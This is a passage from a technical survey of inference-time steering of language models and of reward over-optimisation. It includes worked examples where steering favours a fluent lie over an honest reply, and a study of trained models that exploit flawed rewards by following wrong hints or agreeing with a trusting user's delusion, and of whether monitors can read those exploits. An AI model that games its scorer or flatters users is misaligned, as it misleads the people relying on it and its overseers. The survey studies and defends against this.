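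RE-Control had a lower average reward than best-of-1024 in Kanai and colleagues' own comparison, across all twelve combinations of three frozen models, two reward models and two sets of prompts. With Llama-3-8B on one set, for instance, it scored −9.28 and best-of-1024 scored −2.38. Choosing from 1,024 replies is a large advantage over steering a single one, so the result is weak evidence about the two methods' relative efficiency. *Pref-CTRL* reports consistent improvements from also training the value network on people's choices between pairs of replies.

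#### AISP

Kanai and colleagues' alternative, AISP, needs neither a value network nor a gradient. It works in rounds:

1. The program adds random noise to the hidden state at every position, using different noise for each of 32 replies.
2. A reward model scores the finished replies.
3. The program averages the 32 sets of noise, giving more weight to those that led to high rewards.
4. It centres the next round's noise on this average and repeats.

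After 32 rounds, the program returns the best of all 1,024 replies. The weights are proportional to exp(λ·r), apart from a correction that keeps the noise from drifting too far. With one round and a very large λ, all the weight goes to the top reply, and AISP becomes a form of best-of-N.

AISP had the highest average reward in eleven of the twelve combinations, though some margins over best-of-1024 were only a few hundredths of a point. It started behind best-of-N and overtook it in later rounds. With Llama-3-8B and one of the reward models, GPT-4 preferred AISP's replies by 51.3% to 42.0% on one set of prompts and was evenly split on the other. Both reward models score general quality and don't take a written norm as input.

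Within a round, the noise at each token position has the same centre for every reply, which may be a weakness. As replies diverge, the fortieth token may be part of a warning in one and part of an example in another, so the best change for one may be wrong for the other.

#### Minimally invasive steering

Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, also search by sampling, but they use REINFORCE to estimate a gradient for u. Their method, MISVO, makes the tokens in a reply more likely if that reply scored higher than the others in its round, and less likely if it scored lower. The scorer can be anything that returns a number, because MISVO never backpropagates through it.

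The method gets its name from a penalty on changes to the model's predictions. For small changes, the KL divergence at one position is about

½ · variance of W·u under the model's probabilities

In the three-token example, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, raising every logit by 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the variance is correctly zero. Raising only A's logit by 1 gives a penalty of 0.12, while the true divergence is 0.09. Raising only C's logit by 1 gives a penalty of 0.045, while the true divergence is 0.07. The approximation is already rough for a change of 1, and Entesari and colleagues acknowledge that it gives no guarantee for large changes.

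The penalty seems to help in practice. On 100 prompts with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, MISVO reached a reward of 9.60 with a divergence of 47.5 nats, compared with 9.28 and 303.9 nats for AISP. Without the penalty, the reward was 9.31 and the divergence was 162.2 nats. These divergences add up the changes over whole replies, measured on text that the unsteered model wrote.

The researchers also used a scorer that has no gradient, the share of tests that a program passes. The table gives the average pass rate on 120 programming problems, with the same number of sampled replies for each method. For AISP, it shows the better of two settings.

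| Frozen model | Best-of-N | AISP | MISVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5, 1.2B | 70.3% | 67.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 73.9% | 74.2% | 76.1% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 73.3% | 70.8% | 73.3% |

MISVO's lead is small and disappears with the largest model. MISVO is also slower than best-of-N for the same number of replies. With the 1.2-billion-parameter model on ordinary prompts, MISVO took 49.3 seconds per prompt, compared with 24.4 for best-of-256, and its peak memory use was nearly three times as high. Best-of-N could have drawn about 500 replies in the time MISVO took, but Entesari and colleagues don't report a comparison at equal running time.

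Like value functions, AISP and MISVO could use a closed judge, or one that reasons before it answers, but the judge would have to score hundreds of replies for each one the user sees. GGRO scores at most eight versions of each segment, so it should need less compute when a suitable open scorer exists.

#### AWOT

Yang, Jian and colleagues dispense with a learned scorer. They noticed that models trained to write positive text give higher logits to positive words than to negative ones at every step, even when the model writes neither. Their method, AWOT, creates this gap directly. It raises

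φ = average of h·e(positive words) − average of h·e(negative words)

where e(v) is token v's row in W. The program takes gradient steps on h, and either a penalty or a limit on the number of steps keeps it near its original value.

Since φ is a linear function of h, its gradient is always the same vector, the average row of the positive words minus the average row of the negative ones. With a fixed number of plain gradient steps, AWOT therefore amounts to adding one constant vector to every hidden state, and the program could compute that vector once, before generation begins. Unlike the gradients in SEA or GGRO, this vector does not depend on the reply's content.

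For film reviews, the researchers picked words such as "great" and "awful" by hand. For helpfulness and harmlessness, they chose words automatically by comparing a small base model with its trained chat version, so this variant needs an already aligned model. The results for LLaMA2 on HH-RLHF follow.

| Version | 7B: reward | 7B: win rate | 13B: reward | 13B: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.48 | 16% | 2.52 | 18% |
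| With a safety prompt | 2.58 | 16.5% | 2.54 | 18% |
| With AWOT | 2.84 | 30% | 3.07 | 36% |
| Trained chat version | 4.19 | 46% | 4.43 | 51% |

Yang and colleagues' method clearly beats the prompt on these base models, but it closes less than half of the reward gap to the trained version. It suits norms that show up in individual words, such as being positive or avoiding insults. It suits "Do not deceive the reader" less well, since "The supplement works" can deceive without containing a dishonest word. For that norm, a scorer that evaluates the whole claim should do better, and the gradient of its score with respect to the logits could guide the choice of tokens.

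### What each method needs

The costs in the table are additions to ordinary generation, and exclude any training done beforehand.

| Method | Scorer | Scorer's gradient | Access to the frozen model | Added cost per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm in the prompt | None | No | Text only | A slightly longer prompt |
| NORMCRAFT | None, but a model that writes norms | No | Text only | One call to the norm writer |
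| OPAD | None | No | Next-token probabilities | About double the time |
| Linear Alignment | None | Estimated from two prompts | Next-token predictions | A second prediction per token |
| Value augmented sampling | Value function trained on any scorer's ratings | No | Next-token probabilities | Value function run on about 20 candidates per token |
| RE-Control | Value network trained on hidden states | Yes, through the small network | Hidden states | Several small gradient steps per token |
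| AISP | Any | No | Hidden states | 1,024 sampled and scored replies in the main tests |
| MISVO | Any | No | Hidden states and W | 256 to 1,024 sampled and scored replies |
| AWOT | Two lists of words | Constant, from the word lists | Hidden states and W | Small |
| GGRO | Open weights, usually the same vocabulary | Yes | Logits | A backward pass through the scorer and up to eight versions per segment |
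| SEA and ∇-Reasoner | Open weights, same vocabulary | Yes | Logits and weights | Repeated backward passes through both models |

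## What happens when the scorer is optimised too hard

SEA, ∇-Reasoner and GGRO all push text towards a higher score, but the score is only a proxy for what the operator wants. Over-optimisation means raising the score past the point where the text stops getting closer to what the operator wants. Researchers also call this reward hacking, especially when the text exploits a particular flaw in the scorer. Even a scorer that correctly judges almost everything the model writes can do damage if it overrates a few rare replies.

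### An example with three replies

Suppose a reader asks whether a supplement works, and the frozen model has three possible replies. A vague reply has a probability of 0.70 and a true score of 0. An honest reply has a probability of 0.299 and a true score of 1. The third is a lie padded with phrases about honesty, and it has a probability of 0.001 and a true score of −2. The agreement scorer gives the three replies 0, 1 and 4, so it is right about 99.9% of what the model normally writes. The steering formula produces these averages:

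| λ | Probability of the honest reply | Probability of the lie | Average proxy score | Average true score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.299 | 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.006 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.035 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| 1.5 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 1.21 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 2.40 | −0.64 | 3.03 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 3.88 | −1.89 | 6.50 |

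The lie starts out 299 times less likely than the honest reply, but its three extra points multiply its relative weight by exp(3λ). That factor is 20 at λ = 1 and 403 at λ = 2, so by λ = 2 the lie is more likely than the honest reply. An operator who watched only the proxy would see it improve with every row of the table.

The slope of the average true score with respect to λ equals the covariance between the true and proxy scores under the steered distribution. The average true score therefore rises with λ as long as replies with higher proxy scores tend to be better. Here it peaks at 0.45 when λ is about 0.94, where the covariance reaches zero.

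Best-of-N does better in this example. Best-of-13 has an average true score of 0.95, because 13 draws nearly always include the honest reply and seldom include the lie. With best-of-1,000, the draws usually include the lie, and the average falls to −0.90. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a score of 4 counts for no more than a score of 1.1. The steering formula also uses the gaps between them. A ceiling on the score, like the one suggested earlier for a yes-or-no judge, removes most of that difference. Capping every score at 1 raises the true score at λ = 2 from −0.64 to 0.75. But to choose the cap, the operator has to know roughly where the scorer stops being reliable.

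### How gradients change the risk

Best-of-64 has only a 6% chance of drawing the lie. A gradient method doesn't depend on sampling it by chance, because it moves towards whatever raises the score, whether the cause is real quality or a flaw in the scorer. It can reach texts that the frozen model would almost never write and that the scorer wasn't trained on. With soft embeddings, it can even reach inputs that aren't text.

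The choice of optimiser also matters. If the three replies are treated as three tokens at one position, then at λ = 0 the slope for the honest token's logit is 0.299 × (1 − 0.303), or about 0.21, and the slope for the lie's logit is only 0.004. Plain gradient steps would therefore raise the honest token's logit about 56 times as fast at the start, and an operator who stopped early would get most of the benefit and little of the harm. SEA uses Adam, whose rescaled first step would raise both logits by about the same amount. Protection against rare tokens then depends on the filter that keeps only the frozen model's most likely tokens.

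Gradient methods usually compare fewer candidates. Picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to pick an overestimate, an effect economists call the winner's curse. Suppose several replies are equally good and the scorer's errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The top score among eight replies then overstates quality by about 1.4 standard deviations of the error on average, and the top score among 64 by about 2.3. ∇-Reasoner samples at most eight complete continuations and GGRO at most eight versions of each segment, so each choice is less exposed to this effect. Comparing fewer candidates helps less if the gradient has already steered them all towards the same flaw.

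### The first over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect of over-optimisation systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge every reply would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised a language model's output against the proxies, using best-of-N and reinforcement learning. The gold score rose and then fell as the output moved further from the original model's.

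With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score under best-of-N fitted the curve

d · (α − β·d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The KL divergence of best-of-N is about log N − (N − 1)/N, so a proxy that peaked at best-of-32, or 2.5 nats, would lose its whole gain at 10 nats. Reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 samples per reply. Few operators sample that many, so in practice best-of-N is a fairly gentle optimiser. Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, d · (α − β·log d), which means that equal divergence doesn't imply equal damage across methods. Neither experiment passed gradients through text, and the scorers rated general quality.

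### When the true score has a single peak

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, tried to prove that such curves must have a simple shape. They consider a family of distributions with one setting θ, such as N in best-of-N or λ in the steering formula. The main condition is that raising θ always multiplies the probability of high-scoring replies by more than that of low-scoring ones. In symbols, if θ₂ is larger than θ₁, the ratio

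p_θ₂(x) / p_θ₁(x)

must increase with the proxy score x. The slope of log p_θ(x) with respect to θ must also increase with x, and the true score must be bounded. The theorem then states that the average true score either moves in one direction or turns exactly once.

As optimisation increases, the true score can follow one of four patterns. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. Khalaf and colleagues call over-optimisation "inevitable", but only the second pattern fits that description. Which pattern occurs depends on how the true score varies with the proxy score. With enough optimisation, nearly all the probability ends up on the replies with the highest proxy scores, so the true score eventually falls if, among those replies, higher proxy scores go with lower true scores.

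The theorem as printed also seems to need one more condition. Suppose four replies have proxy scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, true scores of 0, 1, 0 and 1, and probabilities of 0.49, 0.49, 0.0199 and 0.0001. Under the steering formula, the average true score is 0.49 at λ = 0, 0.71 at 1.5, 0.42 at 4 and 0.94 at 8, so it changes direction twice. The proof leaves this gap because it applies a standard result about a fixed function to one that changes with θ. For best-of-N and the steering formula, the conclusion holds if the true score has a single peak or a single dip as the proxy score rises. This is reasonable to assume for many scorers, but a scorer with several separate flaws could violate it.

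The theorem covers the ideal steered distribution p*, but not SEA, ∇-Reasoner or GGRO as people run them. In p*, two replies with equal proxy scores keep their original relative probabilities however large λ becomes. A gradient method can favour one of them because its tokens lie closer to the starting draft, or because the scorer slopes steeply between tokens. Nobody has shown that more gradient steps, or a larger λ, shift probability in the way the theorem requires, so a single peak is only a plausible guess for these methods.

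Khalaf and colleagues also propose a way to get close to p* without gradients. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number from a Poisson distribution, adds one, and uses the result as N in best-of-N. If the proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the ideal distribution with the same average proxy score. Replacing each score with its percentile produces an even spread but discards the size of the gaps between scores, which would have helped in the three-reply example.

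#### HedgeTune

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for the best setting before deployment. The operator collects replies that have both a proxy score and a trusted score, and the program converts the proxy scores to percentiles. For soft best-of-N, it then searches for the λ at which the covariance between the two kinds of score is zero, the same condition that gave 0.94 in the three-reply example. For ordinary best-of-N it solves

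∫ t(u) · (1 + N·log u) · u^(N−1) du = 0

where u is the percentile, from 0 to 1, and t(u) is the true score at that percentile.

In one test, Khalaf and colleagues sampled 60,000 replies to a single prompt and altered the proxy so that, at the top of its range, a higher proxy score meant a lower true score. Even when this affected only the top 5% of replies, a well-chosen λ gave a true score about 10% higher than best-of-N from about N = 50. In a more realistic test, they trained small proxy reward models on the choices of a larger one, sometimes with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. They used 800 prompts with 12,600 replies each. Where over-optimisation occurred, tuning the setting avoided the fall in true score. For some proxies that conflicted with the larger model throughout, the best setting was no steering.

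The method mainly needs trusted scores. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a stronger reward model or a language model acting as a judge, but then the result is only as good as whichever model provides them. For a written norm, the scores would ideally be people's verdicts on whether each reply complies, and every new norm would need its own set. An operator could similarly tune a gradient method by trying several values of λ on labelled prompts. No theorem rules out a second peak there, so a broad search would be safer than stopping at the first one.

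### GGRO with more computation

Lin and Zhang compared the two kinds of method on questions from the MMLU-Pro validation set. They used the 8B Llama model with the 8B Skywork reward model, which scores general quality and doesn't take a norm as input. They raised N from 2 to 48 for best-of-N, and the number of versions of each segment from 1 to 8 for GGRO. They plotted accuracy and reward against time per question.

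Best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell, while its reward kept rising. GGRO's accuracy rose over the whole range, and its reward rose moderately before levelling off. Lin and Zhang conclude that GGRO resists reward hacking better because it compares only a few candidates at a time and so seldom encounters the extreme scores where reward models make the worst mistakes.

The plots fit that explanation, but GGRO may instead have optimised the proxy less hard, since its reward levelled off while best-of-N's kept climbing. Stopping at a moderate reward would avoid over-optimisation for the same reason that a small λ does. Comparing accuracy at equal reward would separate the two explanations, as would running GGRO with 32 or 64 versions per segment to see whether its accuracy eventually falls too. The distinction may not matter much to an operator with a limited budget, since GGRO was the better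 choice at the budgets that Lin and Zhang tried.

Yuan and colleagues' results show a similar pattern for best-of-N, though they don't present it as reward hacking. On the MATH problems, going from best-of-8 to best-of-64 raised the average reward from 4.84 to 7.41 but lowered accuracy from 19.5% to 16.0% (from 39 correct answers to 32). On the easier GSM8K problems, reward and accuracy rose together. The drop of seven answers is small enough to be chance, but it agrees with Lin and Zhang's finding that this pattern occurs on harder questions. SEA had the highest reward on MATH (10.83) and also the highest accuracy, so a high reward alone isn't a sign of hacking.

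### What SEA's divergence measures

Yuan and colleagues tested SEA for reward hacking by asking three outside language models to judge its replies and by reporting its KL divergence from the frozen model. A method that outside judges rate highly and that stays close to the frozen model should be relying less on the scorer's flaws. The last column below gives log N − (N − 1)/N for comparison.

| Method | GPT-4o win rate | Qwen-Max win rate | DeepSeek-R1 win rate | Reported KL | KL from the formula |
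|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 70.69% | 66.15% | 73.45% | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Best-of-64 | 73.03% | 69.25% | 75.39% | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| Best-of-128 | 74.62% | 70.96% | 75.77% | 3.86 | 3.86 |
| Best-of-256 | 74.81% | 71.15% | 75.58% | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| SEA | 90.45% | 91.31% | 93.21% | 3.91 | no formula |

SEA has a large lead with the judges. Its reported divergence of 3.91 suggests that it achieves this without moving further from the base model than best-of-128 does, but the divergence figures for the two methods may not measure the same thing.

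The best-of-N values match the formula to two decimal places, so Yuan and colleagues almost certainly calculated them that way. The formula gives the divergence for a whole reply, whatever its length. No such formula exists for SEA, and the paper doesn't explain how they calculated 3.91. Its plots show the divergence at each token position for a few harmful requests. By the end of the optimisation, the divergence is around 5 at most positions and close to 8 at later ones.

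The divergence for a whole reply is the sum of the average divergences at each step, so it can't be smaller than the contribution of any one token. If the plotted requests are typical, 3.91 can't be the total. It could be an average per token, in which case a 50-token reply would have a total of about 196 nats. Best-of-N would need an N with 86 digits to reach that divergence. A total in the hundreds is quite believable, given Entesari and colleagues' figures for whole replies.

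Other explanations are possible. The plots come from a few attack prompts, where SEA has to change the text a lot, while the 3.91 may cover milder prompts. The plots also compare the optimised predictions with the predictions for the first draft, which isn't exactly the quantity in the sum. And the revision prompt rewrites the text afterwards, so the divergence of the logits doesn't describe the final reply. Whatever the 3.91 measures, it is poor evidence that SEA stays as close to the frozen model as best-of-128 does.

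The judges' verdicts are stronger evidence. Three different models preferred SEA by a wide margin, and all three would be unlikely to prefer a reply that merely exploited flaws in the reward model. But best-of-N's win rates rise or stay about level as N grows, so best-of-N wasn't over-optimised in this test either, and the comparison can't show which method better resists over-optimisation. It also includes only one setting of SEA, although over-optimisation appears as the scorer is optimised harder. Lin and Zhang's rerun found SEA's replies less helpful than replies generated without steering, so the favourable verdict may depend on the models, the settings or the judge.

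#### A weaker reward model

When Yuan and colleagues gave SEA a weaker reward model as its scorer, harmful replies from the 1B model nearly doubled but stayed far below the unsteered rate. The weaker reward model ranks 51st for safety on RewardBench with a score of 86.8, compared with 10th and 92.7 for the stronger one. Yuan and colleagues take the limited rise in harmful replies as a sign that SEA works well with an imperfect scorer.

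The result shows that a moderately worse scorer is still useful for refusing obviously harmful requests. AdvBench is an easy case, though, since nearly any reward model will score a refusal above instructions for a crime. A weak scorer would probably do more damage with a norm like "do not mislead by leaving things out", where good and bad replies look alike. In Wang and colleagues' tests of ∇-Reasoner, a larger and stronger reward model raised accuracy by only 0.4 points on MATH-500 and 0.3 on AMC. Neither experiment varied the strength of steering, so neither shows whether a better scorer would change the point at which true quality starts to fall.

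### Keeping the text close to the frozen model

The most common safeguard is the fluency term, which rewards text that is likely under the frozen model. Wang and colleagues include it in ∇-Reasoner's objective because a reward model is most reliable on the kind of text the frozen model normally writes, and the term should keep the optimiser close to such text.

SEA's ablation gives some support for using a fluency term. Without the fluency gradient, harmful replies from the 1B model more than doubled. The average reward also fell, from −5.61 to −6.46 on AdvBench and from −3.64 to −3.87 on TruthfulQA. It should have risen if the term had mainly been stopping the optimiser from exploiting the reward model, so the term seems instead to have helped SEA find good text. This reading is less certain because the revision step could have removed high-scoring nonsense before the final reward was measured.

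The term has two weaknesses. It penalises unlikely text, but a lie such as "The supplement works" can be fluent and likely. The penalty is also finite, so a large enough λ will overcome it. In the three-reply example, the lie's log-probability is 5.7 lower than the honest reply's, but at λ = 2 its higher score adds 6, which is enough to outweigh the difference.

A limit on the KL divergence can fail even when λ is modest, if the scorer makes rare but enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, cited by Khalaf and colleagues, found that a KL penalty doesn't prevent reward hacking in reinforcement learning when the errors have this pattern. Suppose the scorer gave the lie 1,000 points instead of 4. Raising the lie's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 would add 9 points to the average proxy score and only 0.014 nats of divergence, while the true score would fall slightly. A cap on the score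 prevents this failure, so the two safeguards work better together.

### Stopping early

The clearest evidence that too much gradient steering can make output worse comes from EntRGi, the method for diffusion language models. Tejaswi and colleagues varied the number of gradient steps before each token and measured the reward and the separate judge's score, averaged over three reward models. On JudgeBench and RM-Bench, both measures improved up to three or four steps and then got worse. On RewardBench 2, the reward generally improved up to five steps, but the judge's score fell sharply beyond four.

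Extra optimisation steps led to two different failures. On RewardBench 2, the proxy reward and the judge's ratings diverged, which is over-optimisation in the usual sense. On the other two collections, even the proxy reward fell, so the extra steps were probably no longer improving the text by any measure. This may be because the gradient no longer predicted how the scorer would rate real tokens. An operator can detect the second failure by monitoring the reward on finished replies, but detecting the first requires an outside judge.

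Three or four steps is very few, and EntRGi has no term that keeps the text fluent. SEA ran for 50 steps on AdvBench with the 8B model. Its reward typically levelled off within 30 to 60 steps on AdvBench, but the ten-step version was almost as safe, so the later steps seem to add computation and risk there for little gain. On MATH, the reward took about 80 steps to level off. The best stopping point differed between Tejaswi and colleagues' three collections even with the same scorers, so an operator would probably have to find it again for each norm and type of prompt.

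### Using more than one scorer

If two scorers make different mistakes, a text that exploits one is less likely to exploit the other. Suppose a second scorer in the three-reply example gives the vague and honest replies the same scores as the first but gives the lie 0. Averaging the two scores reduces the lie's score from 4 to 2 and raises the true score at λ = 2 from −0.64 to 0.71. Taking the lower score instead raises it to 0.76. If both scorers give the lie 4, neither method helps.

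Reward models are likely to share mistakes in practice, because developers often build them from the same base models and similar preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues, whose paper is included in Khalaf and colleagues' survey of earlier work, conclude in their title that groups of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". With a written norm, two judges could easily both mistake words about honesty for honesty itself. A judge made from a different model and a classifier trained on labelled lies would probably share fewer errors than two judges with different prompts.

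*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) modifies best-of-N sampling, in which reply quality otherwise rises and then falls as N, the number of candidate replies, increases. Its method subtracts an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty from each reply's reward, then selects the reply with the highest result. The idea comes from pessimism in reinforcement learning, where an algorithm assigns lower values to options it has little data on. The paper also argues that simply preferring typical replies is too conservative, since a better reply may be slightly unusual.

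A gradient method could subtract the same uncertainty penalty, provided the uncertainty estimate is differentiable. The gradient would then point away from text unlike the scorer's training data, where gradients are most dangerous. But optimisation could also exploit errors in the uncertainty estimate, producing strange text that is wrongly assigned low uncertainty. Each extra scorer also adds a backward pass and usually has to share the frozen model's vocabulary.

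### Checking the result

A separate judge avoids some of these drawbacks because it only needs the finished text. It can be a closed model or one that reasons at length before answering. Tejaswi and colleagues' judge detected the collapse beyond four steps, which the reward on RewardBench 2 would have hidden.

The judge is useful only if it plays no part in the optimisation. If an operator tries 50 settings and keeps the one the judge rates highest, the judge becomes a second proxy, and its mistakes influence the choice. Judges can also share the scorer's biases, such as a preference for long or confident answers. Tasks with checkable answers avoid this problem, so the falling accuracy on MMLU-Pro is more convincing than a falling rating would be. Some checks of this kind are possible for a norm of honesty, such as comparing a reply's claims about two trials with what the trials found. For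 most other norms, people will need to read a sample of replies.

∇-Reasoner and GGRO both compare the rewards of real text before keeping a change. This check catches a misleading gradient but not a mistaken scorer, because the reward model that supplied the gradient also supplies the rewards being compared. In the three-reply example, the check would accept a change from the honest reply to the lie, since the score rises from 1 to 4, and would then reject any change back.

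An operator could use the first scorer's gradient to propose changes and a different scorer's ratings to decide whether to keep them. The second scorer could use any vocabulary, since it wouldn't need to supply gradients. It would still be under some selection pressure, but only from a handful of proposals per reply. None of the tests of SEA, ∇-Reasoner or GGRO includes this arrangement.

### Whether anyone can read the exploit

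These safeguards would be easier to apply if an operator could see what the optimiser had learned to exploit. Biddulph and Carroll (2026) studied this in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, but they optimised a frozen model's prompt instead of steering its generation with gradients. They used an existing program, GEPA, which runs the model on some tasks and shows the replies and rewards to a second language model, which rewrites the instructions to earn more reward. GEPA repeats this many times and keeps the best instructions. For comparison, they trained the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning and looked for mentions of the exploit in its written reasoning.

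Three tasks were built with flawed rewards. In the first, half of the multiple-choice questions contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and models were rewarded for following it. In the second, models were rewarded for agreeing with a user's delusion, but only if earlier conversations showed that the user trusted AI. In the third, models had to write a chain of words and critique each link, and a grader marked the answer down when the critique was honest about weak links.

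When models exploited the reward often, the optimised instructions described the exploit more consistently than the trained models' reasoning did. The instructions also tended to explain it in detail, while the reasoning mentioned it briefly if at all. Another language model then removed the lines about the exploit from the instructions, which lowered the flawed reward, raised the true reward and reduced the exploitation. A language model judged whether each text mentioned the exploit. It agreed with human annotators on 88% of labels, compared with 93% agreement between the annotators.

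The comparison favours prompts in some ways. Biddulph and Carroll chose exploits simple enough for a model to carry out without written reasoning, so the trained models could use them without mentioning them. In most of the runs they also asked the rewriting model to look for exploits, although they report that prompts were easier to monitor even without this request. Still, a written instruction has to contain the strategy in some form for the model to follow it.

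After gradient steering, the operator has the scorer, the final text and a large array of altered logits, which contain no readable instruction. The program can record which tokens it made more likely, and that record is sometimes informative. In Yuan and colleagues' example of a request to exploit software vulnerabilities, SEA raised the probability of "However" at the first position from 0.00022 to 0.0026, and also made words such as "Sorry" more likely. Records of GGRO's nudging tokens and ∇-Reasoner's accepted replacements would be shorter.

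A record of the tokens that steering favoured shows what changed in a reply, but the operator has to guess why. If a scorer rewards talk about honesty, words like "honest" and "truth" should turn up often, and an operator who reviewed many replies could notice. A strategy such as agreeing only with trusting users would be much harder to spot, because the favoured tokens in each reply would look ordinary. The operator would have to compare replies to different kinds of user to see the pattern. Removing the behaviour would also be harder, since the operator would have to repair or replace the scorer instead of deleting a line of text.

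Biddulph and Carroll suggest using prompt optimisation to find flaws in a reward before training on it. An operator could do the same with an agreement scorer before using its gradient to change any logits. If the optimised instructions included advice to mention honesty often, the scorer would need more work. But prompt optimisation can find only exploits that can be expressed in instructions and ordinary text, so it would miss any that depend on odd strings of tokens or on blends of tokens.
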